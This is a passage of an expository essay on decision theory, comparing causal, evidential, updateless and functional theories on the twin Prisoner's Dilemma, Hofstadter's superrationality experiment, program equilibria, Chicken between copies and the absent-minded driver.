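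Halpern and Pass's test for deleting moves does not delete cooperation, because the best payoff from cooperating (2) is higher than the worst from defecting (1). Defecting dominates only if one compares the moves with the twin's move held fixed, which is an unstated assumption behind the argument for defecting.

The discussion under *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* includes a game where this matters even though nobody is tempted to cheat. Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms, each with two numbered buttons. Each wins $100 if both press button 1, $200 if both press button 2, and nothing if they press different buttons.

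Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of moves in which no player could gain by changing only its own move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect. The button game has two equilibria without randomising, one where both players press button 1 and one where both press button 2. A CDT agent that assigns probability q to its twin pressing button 2 compares $200 × q with $100 × (1 − q), so it presses button 2 only if q is above one third. CDT does not determine what q should be. If two copies both start with q at one quarter, both will press button 1, and each will see its twin make the move it thought more likely. A UDT agent compares the $200 from both pressing button 2 with the $100 from both pressing button 1, and presses button 2.

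Two participants in that discussion disagree about why UDT succeeds. One has the agent search for provable facts of the form "if all my instances that observe this take a certain action, I get a certain utility", and thinks that even Dai's first version of UDT finds the better button this way. The other suspects that UDT succeeds only because someone has assumed that Alice's and Bob's choices are linked. For exact copies, that link is already part of the description of the game. The objection matters more when the players are merely similar.

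The post deliberately leaves out the Prisoner's Dilemma because its players value the same outcome differently. Alice and Bob want the same thing, so agreeing beforehand would be enough to keep them on button 2, even if they were strangers. A promise to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma is much weaker, since each player would get 3 instead of 2 by breaking it alone. Exact copies keep the promise only because neither can break it alone.

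### Binding before the copying and after it

Suppose a CDT agent learns at ten o'clock that someone will copy it at noon, and that the two copies will play each other at one. At ten it can install a rule in itself that both copies will then have. Installing a rule to cooperate causes both copies to cooperate and get 2 each, while a rule to defect would get them 1 each, so the agent installs the rule to cooperate. It doesn't need to know which copy it will be, because both get the same payoff.

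Suppose the agent missed this chance, and at half past twelve someone offers both copies the rule of cooperating. A rule installed in one copy no longer has any causal effect on the other, so each copy again compares 2q with 2q + 1 and refuses. An EDT agent would accept the rule at either time, though neither an EDT agent nor a UDT agent needs it.

Soares and Fallenstein similarly say that people who can change an agent's code after the copying should follow CDT and make it defect, but that people designing an agent to play against its own copy should not build it to follow CDT. Making the agent defect is right if an outsider can rewrite only one copy and wants that copy to do well, because the other copy's move does not depend on what the outsider does and the two copies are no longer identical. But if both copies can rewrite themselves, each knows that the other will decide as it does,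 so under UDT a rule of defecting gives a payoff of 1 and a rule of cooperating gives 2.

A CDT agent must therefore bind itself before it is copied. A more general rewrite after that point does not help. If the copying takes place on Monday and both copies turn themselves into Son of CDT on Tuesday, they will still defect against each other, because Son of CDT ignores links older than the rewrite. Each would, however, cooperate with a copy made of it on Wednesday.

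A CDT agent may also never have had a chance to precommit. If a factory loads one program into two machines at the same instant, neither machine had an earlier self whose commitment would have bound both. The link between the two programs is just as strong as if one had been copied from the other, so each machine still cooperates under UDT.

### Six theories on two axes

MacDermott and colleagues classify decision theories by two features: whether the agent updates before it chooses, and whether the theory is evidential, causal or functional. Functional theories set the choice directly, as causal ones do, but in a model that includes logical consequences as well as physical causes. The combinations give six theories, with these verdicts:

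| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes, million visible | Twin Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT (updateful) | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT (updateful) | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT (updateless) | One box | One box | Cooperate |

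In the twin game, the two causal theories prescribe defecting and the other four prescribe cooperating. Whether the agent updates makes no difference here, although it entirely determines the verdict when the boxes are transparent.

Updateless CDT is the most useful of the six for testing the idea of precommitment. Like a UDT agent, an agent that follows it does not update, yet it defects against its twin. MacDermott and colleagues explain this with two diagrams. In the physical diagram, the shared source code is a common cause of the agent's policy and its twin's. Intervening on the agent's policy changes what the code compiles into on the agent's machine but not on the twin's. In the logical diagram, the same intervention changes how the code compiles everywhere, so the twin's policy changes too.

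The theories also need different data. MacDermott and colleagues note that an EDT agent could get its probabilities by watching similar agents. If it watched many pairs of copies, it would find that the members of each pair always match, and that they get 2 each when they cooperate and 1 each when they defect. A CDT agent needs something like a randomised trial, in which an experimenter assigns the acts. If the experimenter tosses a coin to decide what one member of each pair will do and leaves the other alone, the other does not react, and the agents made to defect get 1 more on average. No such trial is available for FDT, because an experimenter cannot change a program's output everywhere at once. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that updateless EDT, which needs only observational data, is probably an adequate substitute for FDT.

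Updating makes no difference in the twin game because the agent has nothing to update on. MacDermott and colleagues extend this point to every normal-form game, the kind a payoff matrix represents, where each player makes a single choice that does not depend on any observation. Choosing a policy is then the same as choosing an act, so in the twin version of any such game, an updateless agent does exactly what its updateful counterpart does.

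So the copies' cooperation has to come from logical or evidential dependence. An EDT agent cooperates without imagining any earlier standpoint, while an updateless CDT agent defects even though it judges its policy by the prior. One can still describe cooperating as what the agent would have precommitted to, but only by choosing a time before noon. In the physical diagram, binding at ten intervenes on the shared source code and so affects both policies, while binding at half past twelve intervenes on only one policy. An agent at one o'clock that considers what it would have committed to therefore needs a reason to choose ten rather than half past twelve as the time of the commitment. The best reason is that its choice now settles what both programs do, just as the rule at ten would have. But anyone who accepts this already has an argument for cooperating that doesn't need the imagined commitment.

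### Hofstadter's letter to twenty friends

The diagonal rule is older than UDT. For a column in *Scientific American*, Hofstadter wrote to twenty friends and asked each for a single move, cooperate (C) or defect (D), to play against all nineteen others. Two cooperators would get $3 each, and two defectors $1 each. If a defector met a cooperator, the defector would get $5 and the cooperator nothing. Each friend would therefore win 19 × $3 = $57 if everyone cooperated, and $19 if everyone defected. Hofstadter told them to consult nobody and to try only to maximise their own winnings.

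Hofstadter hoped the players would all reason that if logic determines the right choice, it determines the same choice for everyone, just as two schoolchildren who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39 although neither influences the other. Rational players will therefore either all cooperate or all defect, and since each gets $57 if all cooperate but only $19 if all defect, they should cooperate. Hofstadter called players superrational if they reason this way, rely on one another to do so, rely on one another to rely on this, and so on without end.

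Fourteen of the friends defected and six cooperated, which gave the defectors $43 each and the cooperators $15. Several defectors relied on the dominance argument. Sidney Nagel lost sleep over the question but could not reject the idea that one player's choice does not affect anyone else's. Scott Buresh came closer to Hofstadter's view. Buresh felt inclined to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed this was typical, and calculated that with six or seven cooperators, a defector would earn about three times as much as a cooperator. Buresh used the similarity between the players to estimate q, but then held q fixed while comparing the moves, as a CDT agent would.

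Most of the friends who cooperated had reasons other than Hofstadter's. Charles Brenner did not want to go on record as a defector, and Chris Morgan tossed a coin. Given what the others did, any one of the cooperators would have won 5 × $5 + 14 × $1 = $39 by defecting, instead of $15. This shows how risky it is to assume that other players are superrational because they are intelligent. It does not refute the argument for superrationality, which applies only to players who can count on one another to follow it.

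Hofstadter has to assume that reason dictates one answer and that every player will find it. This assumption is unnecessary for exact copies, because they make the same move even if their shared reasoning is bad. Lewis similarly observes that partners in general may be alike because they are both rational or because they are "given to the same sorts of irrationality".

### Why a causal theorist still defects

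Lewis thinks it is rational to defect, however alike the partners are and however certain they are of deciding alike, though he grants almost everything that the argument for cooperating relies on. He even agrees that people who cooperate with a partner like themselves are justified in expecting the partner to cooperate. Soares and Fallenstein report that many decision theorists also favor defecting, even against a perfect copy.

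On this reasoning, the twin in the matrix above will either cooperate or defect, and the agent has no influence over which. If the twin cooperates, the agent gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting; if the twin defects, those payoffs fall to 0 and 1. The agent's move is excellent evidence of the twin's move but does not cause it. Copies that cooperate end up richer because each had a cooperating partner, but each still passed up a further 1. A defecting agent can consistently wish that it had bound itself to cooperate before the copying, but it is too late for that now, and giving up 1 would not make the twin cooperate.

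Collins (2022), in *The Prisoner's Dilemma Paradox*, adds that cooperation is unstable. In Collins's version, two prisoners, Andrea and Bryan, serve one year each if both stay silent and five each if both confess. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves ten years. If Andrea concludes that both will stay silent, she should notice that she could save herself a year by confessing. Collins argues that the case for silence wrongly treats one prisoner's decision as conditional on the other's, when the two are separate events. On this view, the prisoners do badly because neither can control the other, not because their reasoning is flawed.

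This is a fair reply for Andrea and Bryan, who know only that they are both rational and both want a short sentence. It is much weaker for exact copies. Collins says that nothing about Andrea's choice requires Bryan to make the same one, but two identical deterministic programs with the same input must choose alike. If one copy switches, so does the other, and both go from 2 to 1.

Lewis's argument survives this objection because it requires only that we judge a move by what it would cause, with the twin's move held fixed. We can do this even if the copies could never choose differently and some of the outcomes we compare will never occur. A defender of UDT replies that the agent is then considering a case in which one program returns two different outputs for the same input.

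Hofstadter illustrates this by imagining the other players' answers in sealed envelopes on the table. If the question were 507 divided by 13 and you corrected your own answer from 49 to 39, you would change your mind about what the envelopes had contained all along, without imagining that their contents had changed. Hofstadter concludes that you should cooperate even if everyone else has already answered. But Lewis could accept this description and say that it supports defecting, because cooperating lowers your payoff by 1 and leaves the envelopes' contents the same, so you gain only a more favorable belief about what they contain.

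The causal theorist's appeal to luck is harder to accept here than in Newcomb's problem, where defenders of CDT can say that the predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this begs the question unless there is an independent reason to think one-boxing irrational, and that the predictor responds only to what people will do, however they decide it. The twin game has no predictor handing out rewards, and a CDT agent is unlucky in its partner only because the partner reasons exactly as it does.

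## The Prisoner's Dilemma between similar agents that are not copies

The payoffs are the same as in the twin game: 2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for a lone defector against 0 for a lone cooperator. Exact copies can't make different moves, so a UDT agent playing its copy can ignore the 3 and the 0 and simply choose between 2 and 1. Agents that are merely similar sometimes make different moves, so all four payoffs matter. In this version, the other player makes the same move as the agent with probability p, whichever move the agent chooses.

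If the agent cooperates, it gets 2 with probability p and otherwise nothing, so cooperating is worth 2p. If it defects, it gets 1 with probability p and 3 with probability 1 − p, so defecting is worth 3 − 2p. Cooperating is better if 2p > 3 − 2p, which means p > 3/4. At p = 0.9, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 1.2. At p = 0.6, cooperating is worth 1.2 and defecting 1.8. A CDT agent defects at every p.

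Using a single p assumes that the other player is equally likely to match the agent's move whether the agent cooperates or defects. More generally, let a be the probability that the other player cooperates if the agent does, and b the probability that it cooperates if the agent defects. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 2a and defecting 2b + 1, so the agent should cooperate if a − b is more than 1/2. The threshold is 1/2 because, in this matrix, a player who cooperates gives up 1 and gives the other player 2, so cooperating is worthwhile only if it raises the probability of receiving 2 in return by more than 1/2.

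The distinction changes the threshold when only some partners reason as the agent does. Suppose a share s of the possible partners do so and will match the agent's choice, while the rest always defect. Then a = s and b = 0, so the agent should cooperate if s is above 1/2. This threshold is lower than 3/4 because the agent never gets 3 by defecting against a partner who always defects.

In the discussion under *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky states the same condition in words for timeless decision theory (TDT), a forerunner of FDT. A TDT agent cooperates only if cooperating makes the other player sufficiently more likely to cooperate, given the payoffs. It defects against a player whose move does not depend on the agent's.

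### Where the match could come from

A figure like 0.9 might come from a record of past games in which, for example, pairs of players who had the same teacher made the same move nine times out of ten. An agent in such a pair still has to ask whether the figure holds for the choice it makes after deliberating.

Suppose the teacher gave both players the same inclination, equally likely to be to cooperate or to defect, and each player independently acts on it 95% of the time. They match when both follow the inclination or both go against it, so p = 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. An EDT agent that knows only this will cooperate. But if it first notices that it feels inclined to cooperate, it can infer that the other player will cooperate with probability 0.95 whatever it does next. Then a and b are equal, and defecting is worth 1 more than cooperating. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, after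 the example of a smoker who learns from feeling the urge to smoke everything that smoking would have revealed.

The correlation between two players' choices is more robust if it comes from their deliberation than from a shared inclination. When both weigh the same considerations in much the same way, the agent's conclusion is evidence about the other player's, even if the agent has already noticed which way it is inclined. This makes shared reasoning similar to the predictor in Newcomb's problem, whereas a shared inclination is closer to the smoking lesion. But an agent that thinks of an argument its partner has probably missed can no longer rely on how earlier pairs behaved to predict its partner's choice.

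### Two designers and two hidden programs

Dai raised a puzzle about this in the 2009 discussion. A powerful being asks two skilled people to each design an AI. Each AI first faces some problems alone, including Newcomb's problem. The two AIs then play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other, and neither can see the other's source code. Each designer receives their AI's total score. Dai assumes that both designers would themselves defect in a one-shot game.

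Each designer reasons that the other AI will never see their program, so nothing they write can affect its move, and a program that defects is worth 1 more than one that cooperates. Both designers therefore write programs that defect, even if they have to add an exception to a decision theory that would otherwise have recommended cooperation, and both get 1. Without the exception, the AIs might have reasoned from their similarity and got 2 each. Committing in advance helped with the transparent boxes because the predictor examined the agent afterwards. Here the designers can also commit in advance, but they commit to defection because nobody will examine their programs.

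Dai disliked exceptions and tried out a rule that would not need any: do what my creator would want me to do. When the program receives an input, it works out what its creator, given unlimited time and computing power, would have entered for that input in a giant lookup table, and returns that entry. UDT also settles a whole table before looking anything up, but it fills in the table using M, which can link the agent's output to the outputs of similar programs. Dai's rule instead uses the creator's own decision theory at the time of coding.

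Dai conjectured that the rule matches TDT if the creator followed TDT. If the creator followed CDT, the program is in effect Son of CDT, and it defects against the other designer's program. Dai's rule is also close to the slogan about precommitment, so the slogan and UDT can disagree in this puzzle. Each program gets 1 if both do what a causally minded designer would have committed to, and 2 if both do what UDT prescribes for closely linked programs.

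Yudkowsky replied that the designers' choices are not independent. Dai had used a single argument to conclude that any skilled designer would program an AI to defect, which already assumes that the designers reason the same way. Yudkowsky said that if three pairs of AIs from distant civilisations had met and cooperated, we would expect a fourth pair to cooperate too, despite having no causal connection to the others. On this view, the designers should consider how far their own decision bears on the other's, just as their AIs would.

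Dai answered with the example of a designer whose brain lesion makes them unknowingly program their AI to defect. If everyone else's AI cooperates, this designer's AI gets a payoff of 3 every time. A designer who was unpersuaded by Yudkowsky, and kept quiet about it, would do equally well. Yudkowsky granted this for exceptions that are rare and unpredictable. If they are common, TDT agents will expect them and defect.

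In the mixed crowd, those who always defect average exactly 1 more than cooperators at any s. At s = 0.6, cooperators average 1.2, while defectors average 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2. But a player whose choice settles what 60% of the crowd will do can't switch to defecting alone. If it defects, so do all the others like it, and they get 1 each instead of 1.2. Dai noted that the share needed to justify cooperating rises with the harm a defector can do. If a lone cooperator lost 8 instead of getting 0, s would have to be above 0.9. If defectors could use their winnings to multiply, a single one might end up with everything, so s would have to be close to 1.

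Neither of them had evidence about how strongly two human designers' choices depend on each other. Dai doubted that evolution would produce many people who reason as TDT requires, and concluded that a TDT agent would probably defect against an AI of alien origin. Hofstadter's experiment isn't encouraging either, because two of the twenty friends picked at random would have made the same choice only about 56% of the time.

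### Logical interventions and conditional probabilities

An agent that follows UDT can fill in M, its mathematical intuition module, by conditioning, as Dai would, or by intervening on a logical graph, as FDT does. The method determines whether the agent may use p, the probability that the other agent makes the same choice. Exact copies cooperate under either method, but *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* argues that for real agents the method determines whether they cooperate.

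Real agents only approximate UDT, by estimating expected utilities from samples or using rules of thumb, and two agents will rarely do this in the same way. In the post's graph, arrows run from the ideal theory to two different approximations of it, each of which determines one agent's move. If an agent intervenes on the output of its own approximation, the ideal theory and the other approximation don't change. The other player's probability of cooperating stays the same, so the agent defects. An agent that conditions on its output instead treats it as evidence about what the ideal theory recommends, and so about what the other approximation will return. It cooperates if the two approximations are similar enough.

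Suppose the agent thinks the ideal theory is equally likely to recommend either move, and each approximation independently returns the recommended move with probability r. Then p = r² + (1 − r)², which is above 3/4 if r is above about 0.854. At r = 0.9, p is 0.82, and an agent that conditions on its move expects 1.64 from cooperating and 1.36 from defecting, so it cooperates, whereas an agent that intervenes defects even at r = 0.999.

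But conditioning also has a weakness when the agent is already sure that the ideal theory recommends cooperating. The agent's own output then gives it no further evidence about the other player, who will cooperate with probability r either way. Defecting is therefore worth 1 more than cooperating, as it was for the agent that noticed its inclination. The post assumes that nothing screens off the correlation in this way, which is a strong assumption about two agents who have both studied the theory.

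Defenders of interventions could reply that the two agents might be running the same approximation. The probability of this would have to be above 1/2, like the share s in the mixed crowd, and according to the post there are far too many ways to approximate a theory for it to be that high. Defenders could also reply that the Prisoner's Dilemma is simple enough for both agents to compute the ideal answer exactly. But on the post's account, a theory is identified with its complete table of recommendations, so the agents would also have to agree exactly on which problems to solve this way.

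This seems too strict, and a commenter objects that the post takes the rules about logical nodes too seriously. The commenter sees the graph as a practical model that different agents may draw differently. Two programs that handle this game alike could then share a node for it, even if they differ greatly elsewhere. But FDT would still need a rule for when two programs are alike enough to share a node, and its defenders have not supplied one.

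The post's conclusion about Newcomb's problem is more tentative. A predictor who models a particular agent uses that agent's own approximation of the theory, so an arrow runs from the approximation to the prediction, and an agent that intervenes can still take one box. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, there is no such arrow between two players who each approximate the theory separately.

### Commitments the other player can read

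Dai's designers defect because neither program can respond to the other. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) considers a game in which two players each submit a program, and each program can read the other's text before choosing a move. Suppose both players submit the program "if the other player's program is identical to mine, cooperate; otherwise defect". The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1. Neither player gains by changing programs, so Tennenholtz calls such a pair a program equilibrium.

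Neither player needs UDT for this, because submitting the program causes the other program to cooperate, which is reason enough for a CDT agent to submit it. The same approach works even for copies that did not bind themselves in time. At half past twelve, after the copying, each copy refused to commit to cooperating unconditionally. Suppose someone now offers both the rule "I cooperate with whoever shares this commitment", in a form that lets each copy check whether the other has adopted it. If the other copy accepts with probability q and otherwise defects, accepting is worth 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q, while refusing and defecting is worth 1. A CDT agent therefore accepts if it thinks there is any chance that the other will.

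Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, describe a similar commitment with divorce lawyers. Flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive towards everyone else, while tough lawyers are always aggressive. Each spouse may hire either kind or play without one. With the payoffs used here, the spouse choosing the row gets:

| | Other hires flexible | Other hires tough | Other cooperates unaided | Other is aggressive unaided |
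|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire flexible | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Hire tough | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperate unaided | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Be aggressive unaided | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than any other choice, and it is strictly better if the other spouse also hires one. Each lawyer responds to the other lawyer's type, not to their move. Kalai and colleagues require this because commitments that depend on the other player's move can be circular. If one player commits to matching the other's move and the other commits to mismatching, no pair of moves satisfies both.

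Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a rich enough set of such commitments, the players of any two-person game can reach every feasible pair of payoffs that gives each of them at least what the other cannot stop them from getting. Here that minimum is 1. Tennenholtz had proved a more limited version that excludes outcomes requiring the players to randomise jointly. Having so many options also makes it harder for the two players to settle on compatible commitments. Kalai and colleagues compare them to a buyer and a seller who have to pick the same contract from a large pile. Talking beforehand would help, even if nothing they said was binding. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium.

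Another drawback of Tennenholtz's program is that an extra space in one copy of the text makes both players defect. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call his equilibria "very brittle" and study programs that run each other instead of comparing texts. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, use proofs, which lets differently written programs cooperate.

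Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, analyse a program of this sort called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't, so nobody can exploit it. With a large enough limit on proof length, DupocBot cooperates with itself, even though it must first prove that it will cooperate, which looks circular. It can find this proof because of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic which states that if a formal system can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, it can prove the statement.

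Similar conditional commitments can lead to very different outcomes. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect, and DupocBot defects unless it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues settled the open question of how the two play against each other. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns either program into the other, and turns any proof about one into an equally long proof about the other. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves. Since no program can exploit DupocBot, it defects and gets 3, while CupodBot cooperates and gets 0. The proof-checking language Lean has confirmed the result.

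Duclaux and colleagues also prove how much the players need to see of each other's programs. If each player could always swap in a program that behaves differently but looks the same to the other, and nobody randomises over programs, the equilibrium outcomes are exactly those of the original game, which here means mutual defection. Dai's hidden programs are the extreme case. The theorem supports the designers' reasoning, but only under their assumption that the other player's program stays fixed. The definition of equilibrium includes that assumption, and Yudkowsky objected to it.

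### Seeing only how similar the other player is

Players may be able to cooperate with much less information about each other than a full program. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) models agents that each see a single number, a noisy measure of how different the two players' policies are. Each player submits a threshold, and its agent cooperates if the number it sees is no higher than that threshold. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus noise drawn independently for each agent from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1.

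If both players submit a threshold of 1, both agents always cooperate and each player gets 2. Suppose one player lowers its threshold to 0.9. The gap is now 0.1, so its own agent cooperates 80% of the time and the other agent 90%. The player who deviated gets 2 × 0.9 from the other agent's cooperation and 1 × 0.2 from its own agent's defection, which again totals 2. With these payoffs it breaks even, because the other agent's cooperation falls exactly half as fast as its own agent's, and one half is also the value that a − b had to exceed. If cooperating gave the other player more than 2, deviating would lower its payoff.

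With normally distributed noise, Oesterheld and colleagues find that both players must submit the same threshold, no higher than the average noise. The agents then cooperate at most half the time, and each gets a payoff of at most 1.5. Other ways of measuring difference can allow unequal outcomes. For example, one player can always cooperate and get 4/3, while the other cooperates two thirds of the time and gets 7/3. Under some natural conditions on the measure, though, the best equilibrium in a symmetric game like this one gives both players the same payoff.

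The agents also have to learn to use the number. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma. The two networks took turns adjusting to do well against each other. In 26 runs from random starting points, they generally ended in mutual defection. When the researchers first trained each network to do well against both its own copy and randomly generated opponents, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation.

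Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, found a similar obstacle. In their model, a player's probability of cooperating rises with its own parameter and, γ times as strongly, with the other player's. Each player adjusts its parameter in small steps to raise its own payoff. If both start out cooperating about half the time, they move towards cooperation only if γ is above a threshold, which is again 1/2 for these payoffs. When the players also had to learn how strongly to respond to each other, starting from no response, they did not reliably learn to cooperate.

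All these arrangements need a signal that the other player can trust and a policy that stays fixed after the signal is sent. A CDT agent that could choose again after the other agent had read the number would defect, since its move could no longer affect what the other had seen. A UDT agent doesn't need its policy to be fixed in this way. But if the other player can't see that policy, the UDT agent faces the same problem as in Dai's case of hidden programs, and has to judge how closely the other's reasoning follows its own.

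## Chicken and the absent-minded driver: when copies do best by randomising

Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, exact copies playing Chicken can randomise to get a higher expected payoff than the best they could get by both making the same fixed move. In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight.

| | Copy swerves | Copy goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Agent swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 6 |
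| Agent goes straight | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |

The players are again two programs with the same code, and each cares only about its own payoff. But each now has its own die, and the rolls are independent.

Suppose the code makes a player swerve with probability p. Both players then swerve with probability p². The agent swerves alone with probability p(1 − p), and goes straight alone with the same probability. Its expected payoff is

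3 × p² + 1 × p(1 − p) + 6 × p(1 − p) = 7p − 4p².

This is highest at p = 7/8, where it equals 3.0625, compared with 3 for always swerving. At this p, both players swerve 49 times in 64, exactly one swerves 14 times, and they crash once. The benefit comes from the 14 times when exactly one swerves, because the players then get 7 between them instead of the 6 they get when both swerve.

The benefit is small and disappears with too much randomising, because the expected payoff is above 3 only for p between 3/4 and 1. A program that can toss only one fair coin should ignore it and swerve, since p = 1/2 gives only 2.5. With two tosses it can reach p = 3/4, which gives the same payoff as always swerving, and with three it can reach the optimal p = 7/8.

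### The rule for mixed strategies

Let A be the table of payoffs to the player choosing the row, and let x be a mixed strategy, meaning a list of probabilities, one for each move. In any symmetric game between copies with independent dice, a UDT agent chooses the x that maximises

xᵀAx = Σ xᵢ Aᵢⱼ xⱼ,

where the sum runs over every pair of moves i and j. The strategy x appears twice because the agent's program sets both players' probabilities. The diagonal rule is the special case in which x puts all its weight on one move.

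In a game with two moves, randomising helps the copies only if the two payoffs for making different moves add up to more than twice the larger payoff for making the same move. Chicken meets this condition because 1 + 6 is more than 2 × 3. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 0 + 3 is less than 2 × 2, so the copies would do worse by making different moves than by both cooperating, even if they took turns defecting.

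Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, extends superrationality to randomised choices in the same way, by assuming that all the players choose the same probability. In his "Platonia dilemma", a trillionaire tells twenty people that if exactly one of them sends a telegram, that person will receive a billion dollars. If all twenty make the same choice without randomising, nobody wins. If each sends a telegram with probability 1/20, somebody wins about 38% of the time, and each person's chance is just under 2%.

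### After the die has landed

In Chicken, a CDT agent that expected its copy to use the best mix would not use it itself. Against a copy that swerves with probability 7/8, going straight is worth 6 × 7/8 = 5.25, while swerving is worth 3 × 7/8 + 1 × 1/8 = 2.75. The agent would therefore go straight without randomising, and if both copies reasoned this way they would crash.

Two CDT agents that correctly anticipate each other can settle on the same mix only if it makes both moves equally good. Against a copy that swerves with probability p, swerving has an expected payoff of 1 + 2p and going straight has one of 6p, and these are equal at p = 1/4. This symmetric Nash equilibrium gives each player an expected payoff of 1.5, less than half of what the UDT agents get, and the players crash 9 times in 16.

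Hofstadter reports that many people object to letting a die decide whether they send a telegram by asking, "What if my roll comes up bad?" Someone whose roll forbids a telegram can't win without sending one, so they seem to lose nothing by sending it anyway. Hofstadter replies that a person who would ignore the die after a bad roll never really decided to abide by it.

UDT supports this reply, because a roll is one more observation. For an eight-sided die, a policy assigns a move to each face, which makes 256 policies. Their value depends only on how many faces they assign to swerving, and seven is best. Suppose the policy is to go straight on a 1 and swerve otherwise, and the die shows a 5. Going straight now looks better by 2.5. But a program that also went straight on a 5 would swerve with probability p = 6/8, which is worth 3 instead of 3.0625, so the agent swerves.

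For anyone who doubts their willpower, Hofstadter suggests a button that rolls the die and immediately acts on the result, so they can't intervene. A CDT agent would install such a device in itself, set to swerve with probability 7/8. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it has to bind itself before it is copied, but here it commits to a lottery instead of a move. After the copying, a copy that expected the other to use the device would refuse to use it, because going straight is worth 5.25 and using the device only 3.0625. This assumes that neither copy can see the other commit, since a player who visibly committed first to going straight could expect the other to swerve. It also assumes that the copies are indistinguishable, since a label assigning one of them to swerve would raise their average payoff to 3.5.

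### The absent-minded driver

A single agent can face the same kind of problem if it forgets what it has done. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a man in a bar planning his drive home. He lives off the second exit of the highway, and getting home is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he drives past both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. He is absent-minded and knows that when he reaches an exit, he won't be able to tell whether it is the first or the second.

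Without dice, he has to do the same thing at every exit, so he can never get home. The best plan is to drive on, for a payoff of 1. Yet when he comes to an exit, he is tempted to leave. Since he planned to drive on, he expects to pass both exits, and this one is equally likely to be either. Leaving therefore seems to be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2. But if he is the sort of driver who leaves, he would have left at the first exit. This must then be the first exit, where leaving is worth 0, so he should drive on after all.

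Piccione and Rubinstein call this a paradox because the driver's preferences have not changed since he was at the bar and he has learned nothing new. He already knew that he would come to an exit.

Suppose now that he has dice and drives on with probability q at each exit. He gets home with probability q(1 − q) and reaches the motel with probability q², so the plan is worth

4 × q(1 − q) + 1 × q² = 4q − 3q².

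The driver's expected payoff is highest at q = 2/3, where it is 4/3. Tossing a coin at each exit would give him 1.25. UDT prescribes q = 2/3 whichever exit the driver is at.

The driver is one person, but he runs the same procedure on the same input up to twice, so his two selves are related in the same way as the copies. Itzhak Gilboa made this explicit by treating the driver as two agents, each equally likely to act first, as Piccione and Rubinstein explain in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), their reply to critics. If both agents would drive on, they get 1. If exactly one would leave, the payoff is 4 or 0 with equal probability, so 2 on average. If both would leave, they get 0. Substituting these payoffs into xᵀAx gives q² + 2 × 2 × q(1 − q), which is again 4q − 3q².

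Gilboa's game also has an equilibrium in which one agent always leaves and the other always drives on, for an average payoff of 2. Piccione and Rubinstein object that the actual driver can't achieve this. He has no way to assign the two parts to himself, just as copies with no labels can't agree which of them will swerve.

### What a causal reasoner does at an exit

Suppose a driver planned on q = 2/3 and now reasons causally at an exit. Over many trips, he would reach the second exit two thirds as often as the first, so if he uses these frequencies, he gives probability 3/5 to being at the first exit and 2/5 to being at the second. He assumes that his choice now has no effect on what he does at the other exit, where he drives on with probability 2/3.

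Leaving is then worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. If he drives on from the first exit, he later gets 4 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3, an average of 2. If he drives on from the second, he gets 1. Driving on is therefore worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5. Since the two options are worth the same, he has no reason to depart from the plan.

In Schwarz's terms, the driver's plan is rationally choosable in the bar and rationally implementable on the road. CDT agents in Chicken can rationally choose the 7/8 mix before they are copied, but they cannot rationally implement it afterwards.

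But indifference gives the driver no reason to follow the plan either. Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* calculates that, if he drives on with probability q at the other exit, his expected payoff changes at a rate of (4 − 6q)/(1 + q) as he becomes more likely to drive on at this one. If q is below 2/3, he should certainly drive on; if it is above, he should certainly leave. At exactly 2/3 the rate is zero, so every probability of driving on at this exit looks equally good. This leads to the article's question of how a theory that rates all these options equally is supposed to output 2/3.

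Aumann, Hart and Perry maintain in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that there is no paradox, although planning and acting involve different considerations. According to Piccione and Rubinstein, the three hold that the driver can control only what he does at the exit where he is, and that because he is absent-minded, he can coordinate his actions only before he sets out. On this view, the plan he makes in the bar partly serves as a precommitment. He isn't bound by it, but he can use it to choose among many equally good options.

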